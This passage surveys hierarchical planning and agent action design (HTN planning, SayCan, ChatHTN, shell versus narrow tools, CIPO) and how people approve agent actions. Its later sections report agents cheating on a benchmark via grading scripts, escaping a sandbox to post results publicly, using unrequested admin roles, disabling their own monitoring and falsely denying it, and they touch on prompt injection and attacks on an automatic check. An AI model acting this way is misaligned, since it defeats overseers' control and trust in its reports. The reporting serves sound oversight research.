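The robot learns to leave the room by the lower door because that is the quickest way out. Although it does each subtask in the best possible way, it takes eight moves when six would be enough. The programmer can correct this by setting a penalty of 2 for leaving by the upper door and 6 for leaving by the lower one, but has to know or guess those numbers. If the programmer had allowed only the lower door, the robot could not learn to do better than eight moves, whatever the penalties.

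Dietterich accepted this weakness because an agent can learn a subtask without knowing what it is for and reuse it in other tasks. The spring-loaded door is a similar case, since the quickest way into the kitchen leaves the robot unable to return.

Mistakes about where a subtask ends can do more harm. Suppose the robot can also move back towards the left room, and the programmer lets the right-hand subtask end either when the robot reaches the goal or when it leaves the room. From most positions a door is closer than the goal, so the robot leaves again and may go back and forth forever.

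### Why hierarchy sometimes helps learning

In the four-room building, agents that learned by trial and error found the goal much sooner with options, even on their first attempt. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, the agent that had only options did worst in the long run, because it could reach the goal only by chance while travelling between doorways.

Later studies tried to explain the early advantage. In 2008 Nicholas Jong, Todd Hester and Peter Stone found that the standard ways of adding options helped only in limited circumstances, and that much depended on how the options changed the agent's exploration. In 2019 Ofir Nachum and colleagues similarly found that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from better exploration, in tests with simulated robots that had to navigate mazes and move obstacles. An agent that heads for one place for a while sees more than an agent that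 changes direction at every step. Agents without a hierarchy did about as well when the researchers gave them exploration methods that imitated this. A designer who adds a "go to the kitchen" option to help a robot learn may therefore be able to remove it afterwards.

### Narrow tools, purpose-built commands or a shell

When a language-model agent calls a tool, the model writes the tool's name and arguments, and other software runs it. Some designers offer many narrow tools, such as "create issue" or "read spreadsheet", and some offer a few commands built for one kind of work. Others offer a shell, which runs typed commands and can start any program on the computer. One shell call can list a folder or run a script that changes a thousand files, so the agent chooses how much each action does.

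*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) describes two influential designs from 2024. SWE-agent had purpose-built commands for navigating code, editing files and running tests. CodeAct had the model write Python programs, so that one action could combine several tools. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) compared the tools of three bug-fixing agents, including SWE-agent. Though their names differed, most of the tools viewed files, edited files or ran shell commands.

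Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, compared five action sets on office work, using the same instructions and two models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. One benchmark, TheAgentCompany, has 174 tasks in a simulated software company, for which they wrote 60 narrow tools. The other, APEX-Agents, has 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, and they used its 20 existing tools. The scores, in per cent, were:

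| What the agent could use | Software company, Opus 4.8 | Software company, GPT-5.5 | Professional analysis, Opus 4.8 | Professional analysis, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools | 44.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Programs that could call only the narrow tools | 52.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 | 37.8 |
| Shell | 69.4 | 67.1 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
| Shell and narrow tools | 67.2 | 66.3 | 47.2 | 45.5 |
| Shell and tools the agent made for itself | 67.1 | 66.4 | 46.9 | 45.9 |

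The shell alone beat the narrow tools in all four comparisons and used 19% to 72% fewer tokens, the units of text that models process. With Opus 4.8, a task at the software company cost an average of $0.37 with the shell and $1.20 with narrow tools. Neither adding narrow tools to the shell nor letting agents save their own tools for later tasks made a detectable difference to the scores, although agents reused about half of the tools they made.

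Granularity explains only part of this result. A typical shell call at the software company contained four commands, but agents made nearly as many calls as with narrow tools, a median of 12.8 per task compared with 14. The shell also gave agents access to functions of the company's software that the 60 tools didn't cover. Some of its advantage may therefore come from this wider range of actions rather than from combining several commands in one call.

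Shell access also let agents cheat. While developing the test, Mak and colleagues saw agents use the shell to copy answers from the benchmark's published grading scripts and to read simulated coworkers' files instead of asking them questions. The team blocked both shortcuts before the final runs. *MCPWorld* (2025) had also found that removing the shell lowered success on hard tasks, and that having one let agents bypass steps the benchmark checked.

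A household robot with the equivalent of a shell could write a new motor program for every call. Its designer could then no longer protect the vase by leaving "move" out of the action set, the way a designer can in HTN planning by deleting a method. Programs that can call only approved tools would keep this protection and still allow loops and combinations of those tools. Mak and colleagues recommend such programs where a company's rules require a fixed set of tools, and the shell where the company can isolate whatever the agent runs. They warn that the results may not hold for later models.

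### The best action set depends on the model

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, found that some models do much worse with only a shell. They gave four models either eight tools, one of which was a shell, or the shell without the other seven. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and Terminal-Bench, 89 tasks for the command line, the models solved these percentages:

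| Model | Software problems, eight tools | Software problems, shell | Command-line tasks, eight tools | Command-line tasks, shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 43.8 |

The smallest model kept calling tools that it knew from training but no longer had, which ended 66% of its shell-only runs on the command-line tasks. The largest packed more into each call, and on the software problems its cost fell by about half. Mistral did better with the shell on one benchmark and far worse on the other, so size isn't the only factor. (With only 89 command-line tasks, the gains for the largest model and for Mistral there could be due to chance.)

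Fan and colleagues point out that they changed more than the number of tools. Their file tools block edits to files the agent hasn't read and automatically check edited code for errors, and the shell does neither. A designer who replaces a narrow tool with a shell may lose the tool's safeguards.

The way a designer presents the same actions can change an agent's behavior and performance. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) offered agents the same operations either as named tools in the style of the Model Context Protocol or as typed commands. In a simulated household, the model Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with the tools and 56.7 with the commands. In a simulated web shop, the scores were 64.4 with the tools and 59.5 with the commands. The two versions of an agent behaved differently at some point in 94.3% of 2,004 paired runs.

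Some of these differences came from badly formed calls. An agent that writes a call incorrectly may abandon a sensible action when the call fails. Shi and colleagues had the agent commit to an action first and write the call afterwards. If the call failed but the action was still valid, the agent corrected only the wording. This raised scores in all six settings they tested, by up to 9 points. Researchers who compare coarse and fine actions without matching their format could mistake an effect of wording for an effect of granularity.

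### Finding the useful tools among many

Minton's problem returns when an agent has thousands of tools. Majumdar (2026), in *Greedy Is Enough*, studied how much experience a program needs to find the few that matter. Suppose that only k of M tools ever affect the reward, and that d numbers describe the agent's situation. Under certain conditions, an algorithm that repeatedly adds the tool that best explains the remaining differences in reward finds the right k with a number of trials proportional to

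k × d × log M

Going from a thousand tools to a million only doubles this number. If any of the tools might matter, the number of trials grows in proportion to M, so the same increase makes it a thousand times larger.

The conditions are strict, though. Rewards must depend linearly on the situation, and the data must include enough trials of every useful tool. An agent that doesn't yet know which tools are useful might have to try every tool that many times, and the total number of trials would then still grow with M. The result is more helpful for using existing records to prune tools than for an agent starting without data.

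### CIPO: learning when to use a skill

*CIPO* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent both single tools and composite "skills", and trains it to choose between them. A pilot study compared the two from the same states. Skills were better in 37% of states, single tools in 21%, and the rest showed little difference. Models with ordinary training didn't use skills noticeably more often in the states where skills were better.

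The method first looks for recurring sequences in successful runs. It ignores the particular values in each call, so reading one file counts as the same step as reading another. For example:

```
search; read; extract; write
search; read; extract
list; read; extract
```

The most common neighbouring pair is "read; extract", which occurs three times, so the program merges it into one unit and counts again. "Search" now comes before the new unit only twice, below the default minimum of three, so the program stops. On real data it makes up to 50 merges, allows at most six tools in a skill, and then removes skills that are rarely useful. These limits prevent the library from filling up with overlapping skills. In a test of different limits, success rose as the maximum number of merges increased to 50, then fell at 100 and 200, which is broadly consistent with Minton's findings.

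The program then turns each sequence into a skill the agent can call. It determines which arguments the agent must supply and which can come from the output of an earlier step. If a skill lists a folder and then reads a file, the agent must also specify how to choose the file.

To teach the agent when to use a skill, Li and colleagues let it attempt a task and find the first point where it could have made the other kind of choice. They return to that point, make the other choice and let the agent finish the task from there. For instance, if the agent used a skill that writes a script and runs it, the alternative is only to write the script. The agent can then inspect the script before deciding whether to run it. The difference between the two results adjusts the rewards:

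```
Δ           =  reward of the alternative − reward of the original
adjustment  =  0.15 × Δ, but never below −0.10 or above 0.10
```

The training program adds the adjustment to the alternative's reward and subtracts it from the original's. If the alternative scored 0.4 higher, for example, it gains 0.06 and the original loses 0.06. The limit keeps this comparison from outweighing success at the task. After training, the agent chooses without trying both.

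Li and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. Another language model judged most of the results:

| Training | Full or partial success | Full success | Success by checking the final state, one benchmark | Reduction in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating successful runs, with skills | 22.9% | 16.3% | 11.7% | 4.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, single tools only | 26.7% | 19.6% | 14.8% | 0% |
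| Reinforcement learning, with skills | 29.3% | 21.4% | 17.7% | 8.8% |
| CIPO | 36.5% | 27.7% | 25.2% | 15.5% |

The final-state check is the strongest evidence because it doesn't depend on a model's opinion of the agent's work. When Li and colleagues kept the alternative attempts but removed the reward adjustment, full or partial success fell to 31.7%, so most of the gain over ordinary reinforcement learning with skills came from the comparison. The models are far smaller than those Mak and colleagues used, and a stronger model might choose well without this training.

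### A trace of the inner steps

Each skill in CIPO keeps a trace, which records every tool it used, the arguments, the result and whether the step succeeded. Li and colleagues argue that without a trace, a composite skill could hide its intermediate steps from anyone inspecting the agent's work. They say the agent also needs the trace to recover from failures. For example, a skill that finds a folder empty stops before trying to read a file and returns the partial trace, and the agent can then continue with single tools. Removing the whole mechanism that makes skills callable, including the traces, reduced full or partial success to 31.1%, but no test removed the traces alone.

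If "fetch" were a skill of this kind, its trace would include "move(stool)" only after the robot had moved the stool, too late to protect the vase. The experiments with tools and skills measured success, cost and the number of decisions, but not whether people could predict what an action would do. The 15.5% reduction in decisions could leave a person less to read, or it could hide more of what happens within each decision. To find out, researchers could show people the name and description of "fetch" and ask whether the vase might move.

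## Language models that write the plan, 2022 to 2026

An agent needs a way to put its available actions in order. In HTN planning and BDI agents, a person writes methods or plans that do this. Since 2022, researchers have also used language models, which can suggest steps for fetching a cup without a stored method because they learn from text that describes almost every household errand.

A language model's suggestions don't always suit the robot. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who has spilled a drink and asks for help. The model may recommend a vacuum cleaner, which is no use if there isn't one in the room or the robot can't operate it.

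### SayCan

Their system, SayCan, controlled a wheeled robot with one arm and 551 short skills, such as picking up a sponge or going to the table. It chooses one skill at a time, by multiplying two numbers:

```
score(skill)  =  P(the skill is a sensible next step, given the request and the steps so far)
               × P(the skill succeeds, given what the robot's camera shows)
```

A language model supplies the first number. The second comes from a value function like those for options. Ahn and colleagues trained it with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the value of starting a skill is its estimated chance of success. With made-up numbers, the first choice for the cup could be:

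| Skill | Sensible next step | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the cup | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| Go to the door | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| Go to the passage | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.190 |
| Hand over the cup | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Water the flowers | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The language model rates grasping the cup highest, but the robot can't grasp a cup in another room, so it goes to the door. SayCan then adds "go to the door" to the text and scores every skill again, repeating this until "done" scores highest. The project website for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* shows a real case where the language model rated picking up a sponge highest, but the value functions changed the choice to finding one first.

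The vase affects neither number. The language model receives only the request and the earlier steps, not what is on the stool, and "move the stool" counts as a success if the stool moves. SayCan also doesn't look ahead, so it would send the robot through the spring-loaded door. It keeps no record of failures, so "open the door" would be listed as a step taken even if the door turned out to be locked.

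Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions. In a copy of an office kitchen, human raters judged 84% of the plans correct, and the robot completed 74% of the instructions. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the value functions, 67% of the plans were correct. The gap was widest for 11 instructions that depended on the robot's situation, such as putting a can on the counter when it might already be holding the can. For these instructions, the value functions raised the share of correct plans from 18% to 64%.

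For the 15 longest errands, 73% of the plans were correct, but the robot completed only 47% of the errands. Small risks add up over a long errand, so six steps that each work 95% of the time all work only 74% of the time. Breaking the errand down was still essential, because the program that controlled the motors completed none of the instructions when the researchers gave them to it whole.

### Programs instead of lists

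Later in 2022, Jacky Liang and colleagues at Google built Code as Policies, a system in which a language model wrote short Python programs for robots. The programs could call a fixed set of functions for finding objects and moving the robot, and combine them with loops and conditions. If a program called a function that didn't exist, the model wrote that function too. ProgPrompt, another system from that year, gave the model a list of the available actions and objects, and the programs the model wrote checked some preconditions before acting.

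A program for the cup might be:

```
def fetch(item, person):
    go(door)
    if locked(door):
        go(passage)
        move(stool)
    else:
        open(door)
    go(kitchen)
    grasp(item)
    go(person)
    hand_over(item)
```

This is close to the Golog procedure for "fetch", but Python runs it line by line without looking ahead, so a door with a spring would trap the robot in the kitchen.

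A task network can also contain bad methods, but people can read them in advance, while a language model may write its decomposition only after someone asks for a cup. The model may name an action the robot doesn't have, such as unlocking the door with a spare key, put real actions in an impossible order, or write a plan that the robot can carry out but that leaves the cup in the dishwasher. SayCan avoids the first problem by scoring only the skills on its list, but nothing restricts how it combines them. With 551 skills there are about 28 quadrillion sequences of six steps, whereas the methods for the cup allowed two.

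### ChatHTN: checking what the model suggests

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2025), in *ChatHTN*, put a language model inside an HTN planner:

1. The planner breaks tasks down with its stored methods, as usual.
2. If no method works for a task, it sends ChatGPT the task's preconditions and effects, the current state and the list of primitive actions, and requests a breakdown.
3. In a second query, it has ChatGPT rewrite the answer using only the names of those actions.
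4. It replaces the task with these actions, adds a "verifier" after them and continues planning.

The verifier is an artificial action that changes nothing and has the task's intended effects as its preconditions. If the intended effect of "fetch(cup)" is that the user has the cup, the planner can apply the verifier only when the user has it. The planner therefore rejects a plan that leaves the cup in the dishwasher. This restores the effects of compound tasks, which Erol and colleagues had removed, but avoids the mistake in NONLIN because the planner tests for the effects instead of assuming them.

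Muñoz-Avila and colleagues expected to need verifiers only after ChatGPT's suggestions. They found that hand-written methods, which had always produced correct plans on their own, could produce incorrect ones when combined with steps from ChatGPT. ChatHTN therefore checks every decomposition, whether it comes from a hand-written method or from ChatGPT.

The researchers proved that any plan ChatHTN returns achieves the listed effects of its tasks, provided that the action descriptions are right, but they couldn't guarantee that it finds a plan whenever one exists. ChatGPT may give a wrong answer, and may give a different one next time, so each test allowed five tries. The tests used one problem in each of three domains: deliveries, search and rescue, and a household robot that cleans and tidies rooms. ChatHTN always found a plan within five tries when it was missing one method or all the methods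 for one task, and the household robot problem took only one try each time. When the researchers made the problems unsolvable, ChatGPT still suggested steps, but the planner rejected them all.

The guarantee covers only the effects someone has listed. Suppose the owner of the vase has deleted the method that goes through the passage. In ordinary HTN planning, this stops the robot from moving the stool to fetch things. But if the door is locked, ChatHTN runs out of methods and queries ChatGPT. "Move" is still on the list of primitive actions, so ChatGPT can suggest moving the stool, and the verifier will accept the plan because the user gets the cup. To protect the vase, the owner would have to add it to the effects of "fetch" and describe accurately what "move" does to it.

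### Turning an answer into a method

ChatHTN discards ChatGPT's answers after using them, so it has to send a new query for every similar task. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025), in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, turn each successful answer into a method. To find out when the method will work, their program starts from the task's effects and goes backwards through the actions. At each action, it removes the conditions that the action brings about and adds the ones that the action needs. For the route through the passage, this gives:

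| Point in the plan | What must be true |
|---|---|
| At the end | User has the cup |
| Before "hand over" | Robot holding the cup and beside the user |
| Before "go to the user" | Robot holding the cup, passage clear |
| Before "grasp" | Cup on the table, table in the kitchen, robot in the kitchen, hand empty, passage clear |
| Before "go to the kitchen" | Cup on the table, table in the kitchen, hand empty, passage clear |
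| Before "move the stool" | Cup on the table, table in the kitchen, hand empty, robot at the passage, passage blocked |
| Before "go to the passage" | Cup on the table, table in the kitchen, hand empty, passage blocked |

The last row becomes the method's preconditions. The vase isn't among them, because no action needs it. The program then replaces the cup, the kitchen and the other objects with variables. This would turn one suggestion from ChatGPT into a general method for moving whatever is in the way and fetching something, such as a book from a study behind another blocked passage.

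Xu and Muñoz-Avila tested the method learner on ten random problems in each of two domains, removing one hand-written method at a time. The learner reduced the number of queries to ChatGPT, which saved time because a query takes several seconds and applying a stored method takes a few hundred nanoseconds. It also solved at least as many problems, because fewer queries meant fewer chances of a wrong answer. Success was low when the missing method was the one for the whole errand. ChatGPT then had to write the entire plan, which in the delivery domain meant 50 to 80 correct steps in a row.

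The learned methods were also rigid. If ChatGPT's answer described rescuing two survivors from a building, the program learned a method for exactly two. A hand-written method can handle any number by rescuing one survivor and then calling itself until none are left.

A later version, ChatHTN+, lets the language model suggest compound tasks as well as actions. *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2026) gives ChatHTN+ practice exercises before real problems. A language model first solves a small random problem and marks which actions belong to which task. The program checks the solution against the action descriptions, then turns each task into a separate exercise, with the simplest first. In the cup example, ChatHTN+ would learn to reach the kitchen and to collect the cup before learning to fetch it.

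They compared this with learning during the test, in four domains and with at most 30 queries. Without practice, ChatHTN+ failed on the medium and large problems in two of the domains, a factory and a delivery problem with random words in place of "truck" and "package". The model's suggestions often looked right for the task at hand but made a later task impossible, as the spring-loaded door does. The planner then had to go back step by step, making new queries along the way, until it reached the mistake.

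By practicing on tiny problems, ChatHTN+ learned most of the methods it needed and reused them on large ones. In the two easier domains, however, practice used more tokens in total than learning during the test. Exercises written by a human expert worked even better, and with them ChatHTN+ needed no queries during the tests.

### Letting the model guide the search

A designer can have the model write a heuristic instead of methods. A heuristic estimates how much work a partial plan still needs, so that the planner can try the most promising plan first. Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had nine language models write heuristics as Python programs. In one domain, where a robot stacks crates, a heuristic by Claude Opus 4.6 added four actions to its estimate for every crate stacked above the one the robot needed: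 lift it, load it, unload it and put it down.

The researchers generated 928 programs, of which 482 solved at least one problem. They compared these with standard heuristics on 180 problems from seven domains:

| Planner and heuristic | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| PyTrich, cheapest way to complete each task | 132 |
| PyTrich, counting facts and tasks that every plan must include | 130 |
| PyTrich, programs from one model per domain, chosen in advance | 143 |
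| PyTrich, best result from any model's programs | 155 |
| PANDA, a leading HTN planner, with its best heuristic | 153 |

The 155 is an upper limit, because the winner for each problem was picked after the results were known. The 143 is also slightly inflated, since it is based on the best of the chosen model's programs on each problem. However, it uses only one search algorithm per domain, while the other rows use the best of three. The gain came mostly from larger problems. Within PyTrich, the fixed choice examined about as many partial plans as the "cheapest way" heuristic on the problems that both solved.

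A bad heuristic can make PyTrich slow, but can't make it accept a wrong plan or discard a right one. PyTrich never rules out a partial plan because of the heuristic's estimate, and the methods stay as their programmer wrote them. The owner could therefore protect the vase by deleting the passage method. If the library still contains both routes, the heuristic may influence which one the planner finds first.

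### Planning once for several servers

The same division of labour can work for software tools. Servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol can't call one another, so the user's software has to pass results between them. Usually a language model chooses each call after seeing the result of the previous one. A job with N calls then takes N + 1 runs of the model, and there is no plan to read beforehand.

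*HTN Planning as a Coordination Layer for Multi-Server MCP Tool Orchestration* (Jacopin, Jacopin and Takahashi, 2026) describes a system that runs the language model only twice, once to call an HTN planner and once to start the finished plan. The plan contains placeholders, such as "the ID of this disease", which ordinary software fills in as results arrive. A separate file links each action to one tool and specifies which part of the tool's output to save.

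In Jacopin and colleagues' demonstration, an eight-step plan looked up a disease, found a gene associated with it, and then searched for related proteins, compounds and articles. It used eight live servers that offered 140 tools in total. Three runs took 35, 29 and 15 seconds and followed the same steps in the same order, as expected, since each used the same stored plan. The reduction from nine model runs to two follows from the design, but any saving in time is unmeasured because the team didn't run a language model on the same job for comparison. The approach can also handle much longer plans, such as one with 611 actions for preparing 96 samples in a simulated laboratory.

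Someone who approves such a plan can see every tool it will use, but not the data it will pass on. For example, a step in the file can be to take the first disease in the search results. If that is the wrong disease, all the later steps will use it. The equivalent in the cup example would be approving "grasp the first cup you find".

### Planning without a symbolic planner

The designers of these systems generally assume that language models are unreliable planners, but much of the evidence for this is out of date. In 2024 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview on Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks. It solved 97.8% of the problems, but only 52.8% when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects. The next year Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that GPT-5, without a planner, solved about as many problems as LAMA,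 a strong classical planner. Disguised names still lowered its score, though by less than in earlier studies. These results can't establish the limits of current models, which are several generations newer.

A better model makes fewer mistakes, but a user can't infer from a high average score that a particular plan is correct. A program can check the plan with little computation by applying the action descriptions in order, whether or not a symbolic planner was used to help write it.

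### Planning and motor models in current robots

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, divides the work of its robots between two kinds of model. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) describes the planning model, which breaks tasks down and estimates the robot's progress. To move the robot, the planning model calls either a function written by a developer or a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements. In July 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presented a successor that can also coordinate several robots. On the same day, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced control of a robot's whole body, "from feet to fingertips".

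Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced the latest motor model in November. The model has worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order they were needed on the line. A planning model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The two models succeeded 96% of the time, though a production line, like Kiva's warehouses, is more orderly than a living room. Google DeepMind didn't publish the number of attempts or how long each one took.

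The division into two models resembles Shakey's layers, but the planner no longer chooses from a short list of operators with stated effects. A planning model can send a vision-language-action model any instruction it can put into words, such as "move the stool slowly" or "put the vase on the floor first". The robot can therefore take actions that no programmer listed, including ones that would save the vase. With a plan library, a program could work out what "fetch the cup" must change and what it may change. It can't do this for an instruction in words, because the instruction has no list of effects.

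## What people approve and what agents then do, 2022 to 2026

Even without a list of effects, a person can allow or refuse an instruction such as "fetch the cup". This protects them only if the wording tells them enough to judge the instruction. It may be broad enough to allow both harmless and harmful ways of carrying it out. It may be specific but have an effect that nobody has listed, as with the vase in the "move the stool" example. Or the agent may add a step that nobody asked for to get past an obstacle, such as searching the user's coat for the key to the kitchen door.

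Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested agents on tasks that roughly correspond to these three problems. The agents operated a simulated desktop computer and had at most 15 steps for each of 90 tasks. In every task, simply pressing ahead would lead to trouble. The researchers call the tendency to press ahead anyway "blind goal-directedness". A language model judged whether each agent intended the unwanted action and whether it completed it. The averages for nine models were:

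| Type of task | Intended the unwanted action | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Harmless request that is harmful in context | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Contradictory or impossible request | 87.4% | 28.9% |
| All tasks | 80.8% | 41.3% |

These rates don't show how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably provoked the behaviour. The judge was also slightly too strict. In a sample of 48 runs, people disagreed with about one in eleven of its findings that an agent had the unwanted intention. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their rates ranged from 63.3% for Claude Opus 4 to 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Telling the agents to consider safety and context, or to pause and reflect before acting, lowered the rates but left many failures.

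### Steps too broad to judge

In one of the ambiguous tasks, the user says the folder should contain a script for organizing files and asks the agent to run it. The folder contains two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name without opening it, and lost all the files. The request fit both scripts, and a user who thought there was only one would have had no reason to word it differently. In other tasks, agents invented missing details, such as an email address or the amount of a transfer.

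People also give broad permissions on purpose, to save time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask before it runs a shell command, and users can write standing rules for commands that need no approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active command-line users had written such a rule by June. Many of the rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which permits almost anything because the agent writes the program.

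### Harmless steps with unlisted effects

Another task in *Just Do It!?* asks the agent to copy a file's text into a comment on someone's post. The file contains a death threat, and agents posted it. Shayegani and colleagues note that an agent would refuse if the threat were in the request itself. In a similar task, agents shared meeting notes with colleagues and overlooked private remarks in the same document.

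A person who approved "copy the text into a comment" would have approved an accurate description that left out a fact they needed about the file. Similarly, "move the stool" is harmless unless there is a vase on it. A check on such steps therefore has to look at the circumstances as well as the description. For example, before Claude Code uploads code, Anthropic's automatic check looks up whether the destination is public or private. Before a command that could discard changes, it checks for unsaved changes.

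Designers can also create unlisted effects by simplifying a planner's model to make it faster. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (2019) gives a formal definition of one kind. Let T(s, a, s′) be the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and let θ′(s, a) be the outcomes that the simplified model M′ keeps. D(s′) is true if a person has marked s′ as a state where it would be risky for the agent to stop and think. The negative side effects of planning with M′ are then:

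```
NSE(M′)  =  { s′ :  T(s, a, s′) > 0,  D(s′) is true,  and s′ ∉ θ′(s, a) }
```

For the robot, s′ could be the moment when the vase starts to tip. The simplified model left this possibility out, so the robot would have to work out a plan while the vase falls. The paper recommends adding detail to the model at the states that lead to the risky state, because adding it at the risky state itself doesn't solve the problem. For the robot, this means considering the vase before touching the stool.

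### Means that nobody asked for

One of the impossible tasks was to set aside 20,000 gigabytes of disk space as extra memory. After failing in the settings window, some agents ran low-level disk commands, and sometimes the computer would no longer start.

Deployed agents also add steps of this kind. Anthropic describes some examples from inside the company that its automatic check stopped. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, one agent tried to publish it on a public site. Another agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, tried to use a role with full administrative control. Both requests were clear, and a person reading them would not have expected the steps the agents chose.

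More capable agents can find more steps that people did not approve. OpenAI had a model improve the training of a small language model and told it to post the results only in the company's chat. The public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to submit results publicly. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to prevent outside access, and then made the public submission. Earlier models had given up on submitting publicly.

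In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened the software that monitors them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent switched off alerts to the security team while working on a repair. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the chat history, and it took this as a reason to suppress the alerts. The other agent was migrating a program and removed its monitor to match a reference version, then told the user that it had not. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and read routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

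OpenAI suggested that the agents' behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. In a document about its model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and that these were aimed at completing the user's task, not at any independent goal.

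That explanation fits the failed upload well but the false denial less well, since denying the removal did nothing to complete the migration, though the agent may have lost track of what it had done. Either way, the agent's account was wrong, so the user needed a record of its actions, like the traces that CIPO keeps for its skills.

Newer models seem to take such steps less often, at least in tests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. However, Mythos 5.2's outputs mentioned a suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

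### Approving every action

If a person approves every action, the agent can't add a step without asking, but approving takes time and attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that when every file change and shell command needs approval, nobody can start a large task and walk away. People may also stop reading the requests. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported that users approved about 93% of requests, and the figure in August was 97%.

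Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test for carelessness directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on a coding task in an environment set up for the study. At some point, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

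The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic check, which is a language model, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and missed six that they refused, so using both would have stopped 943.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful than developers who were. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a product that interrupts people less. But the testers' performance fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Having little at stake doesn't readily explain that decline, but one would expect it if repeated requests reduce attention.

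Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for different kinds of work, and because a language model graded the sessions.

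Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI safety, designed attacks to get past the automatic check, which still missed 7% of them after improvements. Anthropic recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Approving a plan

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. This suggests that people read plans more carefully, though they may reject many of them because they want a different design rather than because they noticed a danger. The experiment with the dangerous command included only permission requests, so it doesn't show whether the testers would have noticed the same command in a plan.

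In the cup example, the user has to answer at least six requests to approve every action, but only one to approve the plan. That one approval is enough if the plan includes the stool. If the plan is only "get to the kitchen, collect the cup, bring it back", the user has approved both routes and perhaps the search of the coat.

An approved plan also can't include steps that the agent adds later. OpenAI argues that when a model works alone for hours or weeks, controls on individual actions no longer account for where the whole run is heading. Approval at the start covers the whole run, but only as the agent planned it then. A designer could require the agent to ask again before taking any kind of action that isn't in the plan. The robot could then open the door without asking, but would have to ask before looking in the coat. The more detailed the approved plan, the more often the agent has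 to ask, so this only partly spares people from approving every action.

Another option is to let the agent choose its own steps but limit what those steps can affect. In a sandbox, an agent can run any command without reaching the user's other files or accounts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability.

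### Writing the program before reading anything

An agent's plan can also change because of something it reads on the way. An email or web page may contain instructions from an attacker, and a language model can mistake them for the user's. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed a system called CaMeL (2025) to prevent it by fixing the plan first:

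1. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a program for it in a restricted form of Python.
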